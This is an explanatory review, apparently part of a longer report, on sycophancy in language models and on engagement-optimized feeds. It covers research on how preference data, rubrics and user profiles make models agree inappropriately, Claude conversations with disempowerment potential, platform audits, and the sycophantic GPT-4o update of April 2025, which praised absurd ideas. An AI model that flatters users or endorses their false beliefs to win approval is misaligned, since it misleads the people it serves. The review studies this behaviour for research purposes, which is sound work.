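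The biggest changes in social sycophancy came earlier. On open requests for advice, OLMo 3 offered comforting validation in 26 percent of replies as a base model and 84 percent after instruction tuning. People did so in 19 percent of their replies. The base models' figures are rough because many of their replies were incoherent, but a gap remains when those replies are excluded.

The 92 percent figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, which preference training raised from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. The share of scored answers in which the model took the other side therefore fell from 15.2 to 8.0 percent, a drop of almost half. Preference training also accounts for about a third of the score's total increase from the base model to the final one.

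The averages also hide differences between models. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test, while SmolLM3's never did. The social score in the table also omits some measurements, including three changes in how models responded to conflicts where an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. Preference training made OLMo 3 avoid direct guidance 18 points more often, and Tülu 3 16 points more often. In the other direction, OLMo 3 accepted the user's framing of those conflicts 17 points less often.

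OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, after preference training had ended. Removing approval from the reward therefore does not guarantee that a model will agree with users less.

### A search for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training examples. They recorded a model's internal activity when it gave the answer that matched a user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. They used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding it to the activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made their replies clearly more sycophantic, though it had little effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated this direction.

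Instruction examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning.

This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The top dataset for Tülu 3 consists of arithmetic problems about imaginary people and contains no flattery. A typical problem is to calculate what Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his three children to the pool. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples tend to name people and use words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful style.

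The two stages also train models differently, which a count of examples doesn't reflect. Preference training depends on the difference between the chosen answer and the rejected one. By the researchers' own measure, the chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy in all three models' data, so the preference data did push toward sycophancy, though only slightly.

### What people chose in three datasets

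A month earlier, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the preferences themselves. The Meta team argued that not all agreement is sycophancy, since a chatbot should agree with someone who is right. They built an AI grader that identifies each claim a user makes, judges how well supported it is, and rates the reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It flags "inappropriate agreement" when the reply fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On two sets of examples, the grader's verdicts matched people's about 92 and 93 percent of the time.

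They applied it to three collections of human choices. Anthropic's collection, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, comes from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, people in five countries each chose among four answers. The table gives the net margin, which is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

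| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
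| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is no cause for concern. When the user was wrong, preferences varied by dataset. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals or other people, while the people in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable answers to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

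When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These figures look reassuring, but they are small mainly because most pairs gave people no choice on this point: either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. Setting the ties aside gives a different picture:

| When the two answers differed | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
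|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the more agreeable answer | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| People chose the inappropriately agreeable answer | 58% | 55% | 50% |

In Anthropic's data, people favoured unwarranted agreement almost as consistently as agreement in general. Heavy optimization can turn even a small preference into a large change in behaviour. The chosen answers may also have been better written or more detailed, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three datasets, which would have been the direct test.

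Two other language models, given the same instructions, also rated preferred answers as more agreeable in every dataset. But the three graders flagged between 31 and 42 percent of the same replies for inappropriate agreement, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

The contrast between the datasets fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when users rate answers to their own prompts. In Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. People may most want to hear that a decision is sound when the decision is important. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including their topics and the models that wrote the answers.

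### Rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then looked for other sources of agreement, including the grading rubrics that AI judges use in place of human raters. A language model wrote rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Some of the rubrics favoured it anyway. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

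For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, and those trained on the opposites 36.9 percent, a difference of 2.95 points. The model trained on the value had the higher rate in every pair, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training ended.

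The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to show the effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were positive and others negative. A copy trained on a neutral rubric scored 37.9 percent, so emphasizing the deliberately picked values raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often this happens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

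The largest effect involved no training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt the model into endorsing a doubtful claim. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A description of somebody else made little difference, and a long exchange about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly. When such an exchange came between the description of the user and the message, adding the description raised the rate by 3.9 points.

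All 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, with clearer opinions than most real people reveal, and the researchers think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. A developer who tests a model with its memory of the user switched off may still underestimate how much it will agree when that memory is on. The experiment doesn't show why models respond to profiles this way. Preference training could be part of the reason, because an answer that suits a particular reader is often better.

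### How far the findings conflict

Sharma and colleagues described human preferences as one of several causes of sycophancy. They found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and inferred that predicting text and imitating examples had probably contributed too. Their finding that people's choices somewhat reward agreement also holds up, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same thing in the same Anthropic data using a different method. Yang and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that most sycophancy comes from preference training.

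Even if training on human preferences does not make a model sycophantic, it can fail to remove sycophancy that is already there. Sharma and colleagues noted that if Claude 2's preference model had strongly penalized sycophancy, training should have removed it. Preference training did not remove it from Yang's three models either. The largest reduction on any test was under 6 points, and all three models still sided with users' stated opinions more than 80 percent of the time afterward.

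The strength of the optimization differed too. Yang's models each made one pass through a fixed set of between 169,000 and 273,000 preference pairs. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, the models earned rewards for their own new answers and could discover tactics absent from any dataset. Gao's curve implies that light and heavy optimization of the same proxy can have opposite effects. Yang's results are therefore a fair guide to recipes like those of the three models, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a company trains hard on live user feedback.

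Larger models might be more or less prone to telling users what they want to hear. Yang's largest model had 8 billion parameters and Bhattacharjee's rubric experiment used one with 3 billion, whereas commercial chatbots are usually much larger. Ethan Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and a more capable model may also be better at working out what a user hopes to hear. But GPT-4o Mini, a small model, reacted most to user profiles, and Claude 4.6 Opus, a much more capable one, reacted least, so developers can apparently build a capable model that resists the pressure to please users.

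Some of the conflict comes from using "sycophancy" to mean several things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five different ways of measuring it. They warned that tests based on a user's self-description may not separate sycophancy from personalization, and that asking "Are you sure?" may only measure how stable a model's answers are. The same stage of preference training made Tülu 3 side with users' opinions 7 points more often and abandon correct answers 6 points less often, so whether it made the model more sycophantic depends on whether the concern is political echo chambers or factual accuracy.

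Batzner and colleagues also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people see the answers as sycophantic. The two 2026 studies still relied on AI graders for their main scores, so neither repeated the earlier test of whether training makes people easier to mislead.

The most serious doubt about Yang's conclusion is that much of the instruction data came from other companies' language models, which had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter from human raters, a new model imitating their answers could pick up the habit before seeing any preference data of its own, and under Yang's method this would look like an effect of instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and made a preliminary check on replies by Reddit users. The replies that readers preferred scored only slightly higher on the sycophancy direction than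 the others, and both kinds scored well below the models' training data. This suggests that ordinary human writing isn't the source, but it leaves open whether the other companies' models got their tone from human approval.

The preference stage may have involved less human judgment than its name suggests. One of OLMo 3's preference datasets is labeled "llm_judged", which implies that a language model made the choices. Training on a language model's choices is a poor test of what human approval does, unless the judging model chooses as people would.

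Researchers could separate these explanations by training four copies of one base model. Two would learn to imitate answers written by people, and two would learn to imitate answers from a preference-trained chatbot. One copy in each pair would then be trained on human votes. If only the two copies that imitated the chatbot became sycophantic, the chatbot's answers would be the cause. If only the two copies trained on votes did, the cause would be the votes. The base models and training recipes that Yang and colleagues used are public, so the experiment is feasible at least for small models.

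## Field experiments and audits of search engines and feeds

Search engines and social feeds have optimized for engagement for many years, so researchers can study how this affects their users. Companies run A/B tests on their own services. Outsiders can't change a platform's algorithm, but they have recorded what it shows people, hidden posts with browser extensions, and paid people to stop using a platform.

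### A bug that made Bing look better

In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Two of the executives' main goals for Bing were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a success. Users searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results.

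To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into three terms:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. These invented figures show how the terms can move in different directions:

| | Normal results | Poor results, first month | Poor results, a year later |
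|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 22,050 | 16,200 |

In the first month, the total number of searches is up 10 percent because people need more attempts to find what they want. A year later, it is 19 percent below where it started because some people search less often and others have left. An experiment lasting a few weeks would end long before that.

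The number of users can't show which version is better in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. The number of queries per session should normally fall when a search engine improves, since people find their answers faster, but it also falls when they give up, and experimenters usually can't tell whether users finished what they came to do. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

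Netflix made much the same assumption when it judged its recommendations by whether members stayed. The assumption is fairly safe for search, because few people search for fun and switching to a rival search engine is easy. People may open a social feed out of habit, so a return visit is weaker evidence that the previous visit helped them.

Revenue can also rise without apparent harm to users. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a Bing test of a new layout for ad titles that raised revenue so much that it set off an automatic alarm. The 12 percent increase was real, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and Microsoft found no significant harm to its key measures of user experience. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains that Bing weighs revenue against such measures because pursuing revenue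 alone could lead a company to fill its site with ads. The bug discussed earlier raised revenue more than the new layout did, so a manager who saw only the revenue figures would have preferred the bug.

Recorded engagement can rise even when behaviour hasn't changed. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet recorded clicks increased. The delay probably gave browsers more time to report each click before loading the next page, so fewer clicks went unrecorded.

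### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

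Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects whom people chose to follow. If a user's algorithmic feed contains many angry tweets only because she follows angry people, her chronological feed will contain just as many.

| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Twitter's algorithm |
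|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the other political side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The algorithm showed people more posts from their political opponents than the chronological feed did, so it did not confine them to views they shared. But after reading the political posts it selected, participants felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. The algorithm also made people a little happier, but sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings by whether users come back.

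Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's by 0.18. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would be rated above a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52 percent of the time, or 45 percent if both were political. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm got people to spend more time on the site, so it raised engagement while barely improving how well the feed matched users' stated preferences, and it made the match worse for political tweets.

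Participants rated one tweet at a time, and they may have grown tired of answering or wanted to seem more high-minded than they were. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. But GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' anger and hostility were similar to the participants', so the difference in tone doesn't depend on the participants' politics.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other side as Twitter's feed did, and it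 did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

People who say what they want to see may therefore choose a feed that is more comfortable but no fairer. The simulation might exaggerate this, because it could pick from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and few of them may have been civil tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev have since tried alternative rankings on people's live feeds in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

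The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions might fade within the hour. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. The effects may be different on X, where Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. If a feed can change people's opinions, it may also affect whether they say they liked what it showed them, so asking them afterwards is not a neutral test.

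### The posts people reply to

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, judged X's feed by its users' general values. In the autumn of 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and asked how much each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, mattered to them. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic feed, and compared that ranking of values with each user's own. Scores ran from 1, for identical rankings, to −1, for reversed ones.

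| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Users followed accounts that shared their values, with a match of 0.30 across all users, but the algorithm tended to boost posts that fitted those values less well, with an overall match of −0.15. Yet Democrats and Republicans both thought, on average, that the algorithm slightly favored their values. In a replication, the match was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence is stronger for Democrats.

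Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause, because people mostly like and repost what they agree with but also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but X's published code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post she hates may therefore get more posts of that kind, and argue with those too. If so, X made the same mistake as Facebook, which once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes.

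The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. The figures for likes, reposts and replies come from 961 actions by 149 people, probably including only about 65 replies. The study is observational, and the most popular posts on X fit Republicans' values better than Democrats' anyway, which could explain part of the gap between the parties. Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it. Someone who cares more about kindness than public order may still open X to find out about a riot. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about the tweets themselves.

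Better support for the explanation came from X after the paper appeared. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said that in July 2026 X began to count a predicted reply 15 times as heavily when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The change is still informative because X continues to reward replies and only distinguishes between the people they are addressed to.

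### Hiding toxic posts

An audit can show that people dislike some of what engages them, but to find out whether unpleasant posts actually cause engagement, someone has to take them away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group of them without telling them when it started. A program scored each post or comment by the share of people likely to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the extension hid anything above 0.3. (One of the researchers, writing in ProMarket, gives the cut-off as 0.2.)

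The extension hid 7 percent of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. Their engagement fell:

- An index combining time, clicks, posts, ads seen and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations.
- Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent.
- The number of ads people saw fell by 27 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Twitter.
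- Time on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, rose by 1.8 minutes a day.

People's own posts and comments were also less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. A platform that hid toxic material would do some good that its own figures wouldn't show, and would lose part of its audience to competitors that didn't hide it.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the simple revealed-preference argument that, because people chose to spend less time on the sites once the extension was running, it made them worse off. A user may dislike coming across a nasty post but, having seen it, be unable to resist reading the comments. Adding nasty posts would then raise her engagement and lower her welfare.

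The researchers tested the idea in an online survey of 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points (18 percent) more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task, reasoning that people should ask for more if a post is unpleasant. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount they asked for, and people found a post full of swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version.

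So toxic posts drew people in whether or not they minded them. A platform can't tell from a click on the comments whether a reader is enjoying the bad language or upset by it, and hiding both kinds of post would help the upset reader but deprive the other of something they enjoy. Hiding toxic material may also worsen mental health. In another field experiment, curbing it raised people's scores for symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, possibly because they felt lonelier.

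It is also unclear how widely the effect on engagement holds. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The researchers found no change in how much people took part, how often they visited or how much offensive content they wrote. These trials were far larger than the study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who recruited heavy desktop users, mostly through ads on Twitter. Such users may be unusually drawn to conflict.

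### Paying people to stay away

Economists also measure what a platform is worth to its users by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up, and then paying some of them to do so. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. The median user wanted about $100 to stay off it for that long. By the usual reasoning of revealed preference, Facebook was therefore worth at least $100 a month to half of its users, most of whom got it free.

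The researchers then paid randomly selected people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. They also reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterward, they used Facebook considerably less than before and put a lower price on it.

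A month away from Facebook lowered the price people put on it, although Facebook itself was the same, which shows that people's choices depend partly on what they have recently been doing. But the price fell only somewhat, so most people still thought they were giving up something valuable. The result therefore doesn't establish that the original $100 was a mistake or that people are better off without Facebook. Facebook may supply things that questions about happiness don't capture, such as news of a cousin's wedding. The experiment also included only people willing to quit for roughly $100 or less, so it doesn't show what would have happened to those who valued Facebook most.

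Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied phone use among about 2,000 Americans. They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and a few similar apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and stayed lower for weeks afterward, as one would expect of a habit. Other participants were not paid but got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, and they used the apps 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks.

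Someone who always uses an app exactly as much as she wants has no reason to limit herself, so the fact that people did so voluntarily is good evidence that some of their use was unwanted by their own standard. This inference avoids the charge of paternalism because each person chose her own limit. From these results and an economic model, Allcott and his co-authors estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self accounts for roughly that share. An engineer who treats every minute as a sign of value would be wrong about nearly a third of them, and couldn't tell which ones from the viewing log.

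### Quitting alone and quitting together

Even a person with perfect self-control might use a platform she wishes did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They also asked the students what value they placed on a deactivation that included other students as well as themselves. Some of the choices had real consequences, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

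| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The average user valued her own TikTok account at $59, but would have paid $28 for everyone on campus, including her, to be off TikTok. These valuations are consistent if the worst outcome for her is being the only one without it. Together, they imply that being off TikTok while her friends were still on it would be $87 worse for her than everyone being off it.

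Unlike failures caused by impulse or ignorance, this one occurs even though each student understands her situation and makes a sensible choice. Her choice correctly shows that she prefers having an account to being left out, but not whether she is glad the platform exists. A/B tests have the same problem. When a company changes the app for a random 1 percent of users, their friends stay where they were. The company can therefore learn whether the change makes one person more likely to leave the others behind, but not whether the whole group would be happier elsewhere.

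The students may have been too optimistic about life without TikTok. When the browser extension made Facebook and Twitter less engaging, people spent more time on other social media, and students on a campus that lost TikTok would probably find a replacement within weeks. Students might also pay for the novelty of a month in which everybody quits. But these objections concern what would happen after a platform disappeared. They don't contradict the central point, that students can demand a high price to quit alone and still wish that everyone would quit.

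### How often engagement tracks value

Engagement is still some evidence of what users value. If self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, people would choose the other 69 percent on reflection, at least while their friends use social media too. The likes and reposts in Epstein and colleagues' data matched users' values reasonably well, and Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

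Experiments that remove the ranking have had similar results. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India and replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts for some of them. Their exposure to toxic posts, mostly hatred of minorities, fell by 27 percent, and their use of the platform fell by 35 percent. The size of the drop in use suggests that the algorithm had been finding videos people wanted, since habit and the presence of friends would have kept them watching with either feed. The users with random feeds also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, so the algorithm was not solely responsible for spreading such material, because some users were looking for it.

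How well engagement tracks value depends a good deal on which behaviour a company counts. Reposts appear under the user's own name, and people seem to repost mainly what they endorse, whereas a reply may be part of an argument. A company can sometimes use context to tell what a reply means, as X apparently did by considering whose post the user was replying to.

Enjoyment has a similar weakness. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, so a company that recorded clicks or asked for a rating on the spot would have favoured them. But people who received the first kind felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

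## Records and incidents from deployed chatbots

Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders can't audit them as easily as Milli and colleagues audited tweets. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which hold the logs, ratings and A/B test results, and which occasionally have to explain in public why a release went wrong. Their records cover people using chatbots for real problems. But each company decides what to publish, and it usually changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused an effect.

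### Claude conversations that users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "disempowered", however satisfied she is with the chatbot, to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments don't reflect what she really values, or her actions go against her values.

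A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They distinguish three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot might give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person.
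- Action distortion potential: the user leaves it decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to an estranged parent.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, most of them technical, and a stronger one rated the rest. A summary of the study by Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
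| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in personal conversations, appearing in roughly 8 to 10 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of conversations about software.

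Users had mostly asked for the responses they got. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word over 50 or more exchanges and advise them how many hours to wait before sending each one. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts.

The rates are rough. When the model's ratings were checked against human labels, over 95 percent came within one level, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated as moderate would fall within that margin. The categories also include some sensible behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that deferring to someone needn't be disempowering, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice. Yet a user who keeps asking Claude what to do can count as a moderate case even if the advice suits her values perfectly.

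The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because they include only people who returned to the same conversation and revealed what had happened.

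### What the thumbs ratings show

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made value judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs.

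Ratings plausibly register only harm that users notice, but the method of detecting harm guarantees part of this result. The signs of a regretted action include remarks like "you made me do stupid things", and someone who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief include remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which express nearly the same approval as a thumbs-up.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the higher ratings for disempowerment potential, which is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't merely a result of people rating relationship advice more kindly than code. But users within a subject also differ. Suppose that 1,000 people want a verdict on their partners and approve of 80 percent of replies whatever Claude says, while 1,000 others want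 to talk things over and approve of 65 percent. If the method flags 400 of the first group's conversations and 50 of the second's, the flagged conversations will have an approval rate of about 78 percent, compared with 72.5 percent overall, even though the replies didn't affect anyone's rating.

Long conversations could have a similar effect. Someone who dislikes Claude's manner will probably leave early, before forming a habit of asking it for verdicts. Cheng's randomized experiments are therefore better evidence than the Claude records that people prefer support. The records show that people have such conversations outside the laboratory, and roughly how often.

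Flagged conversations also became more common among rated ones over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Users may also have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would raise the share of other conversations, including flagged ones.

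### A preference model and 360 difficult prompts

Companies train preference models partly on judgments like these, so the researchers tested whether training had led one of Anthropic's to favour disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used a Claude model to write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, then kept the 360 that most often drew one from a smaller model instructed to behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these conversations, and the preference model picked the best from samples of increasing size.

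The share of disempowering replies among those the preference model selected stayed about the same, however many replies it had to choose from. The model did not strongly favor such replies, as the thumbs data might suggest it would, but it did not filter them out either. If a language model already tends to give disempowering replies, training it with this preference model alone would probably leave that tendency in place.

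The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary use. The AI grader was also inconsistent, and sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". When a user asked for a moral judgment, the grader counted a direct answer as disempowering and a refusal as acceptable. A preference model that correctly scored evasive answers low would therefore have done worse on this test than one that scored them high.

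### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on users' approval when it decided to release its April update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. A version called HH inside the company did best in these A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

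HH also did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those it had to pass measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out new models by hand thought it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave HH's good metrics more weight than its testers' unease.

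The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Users soon began posting examples of absurd praise from the model. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

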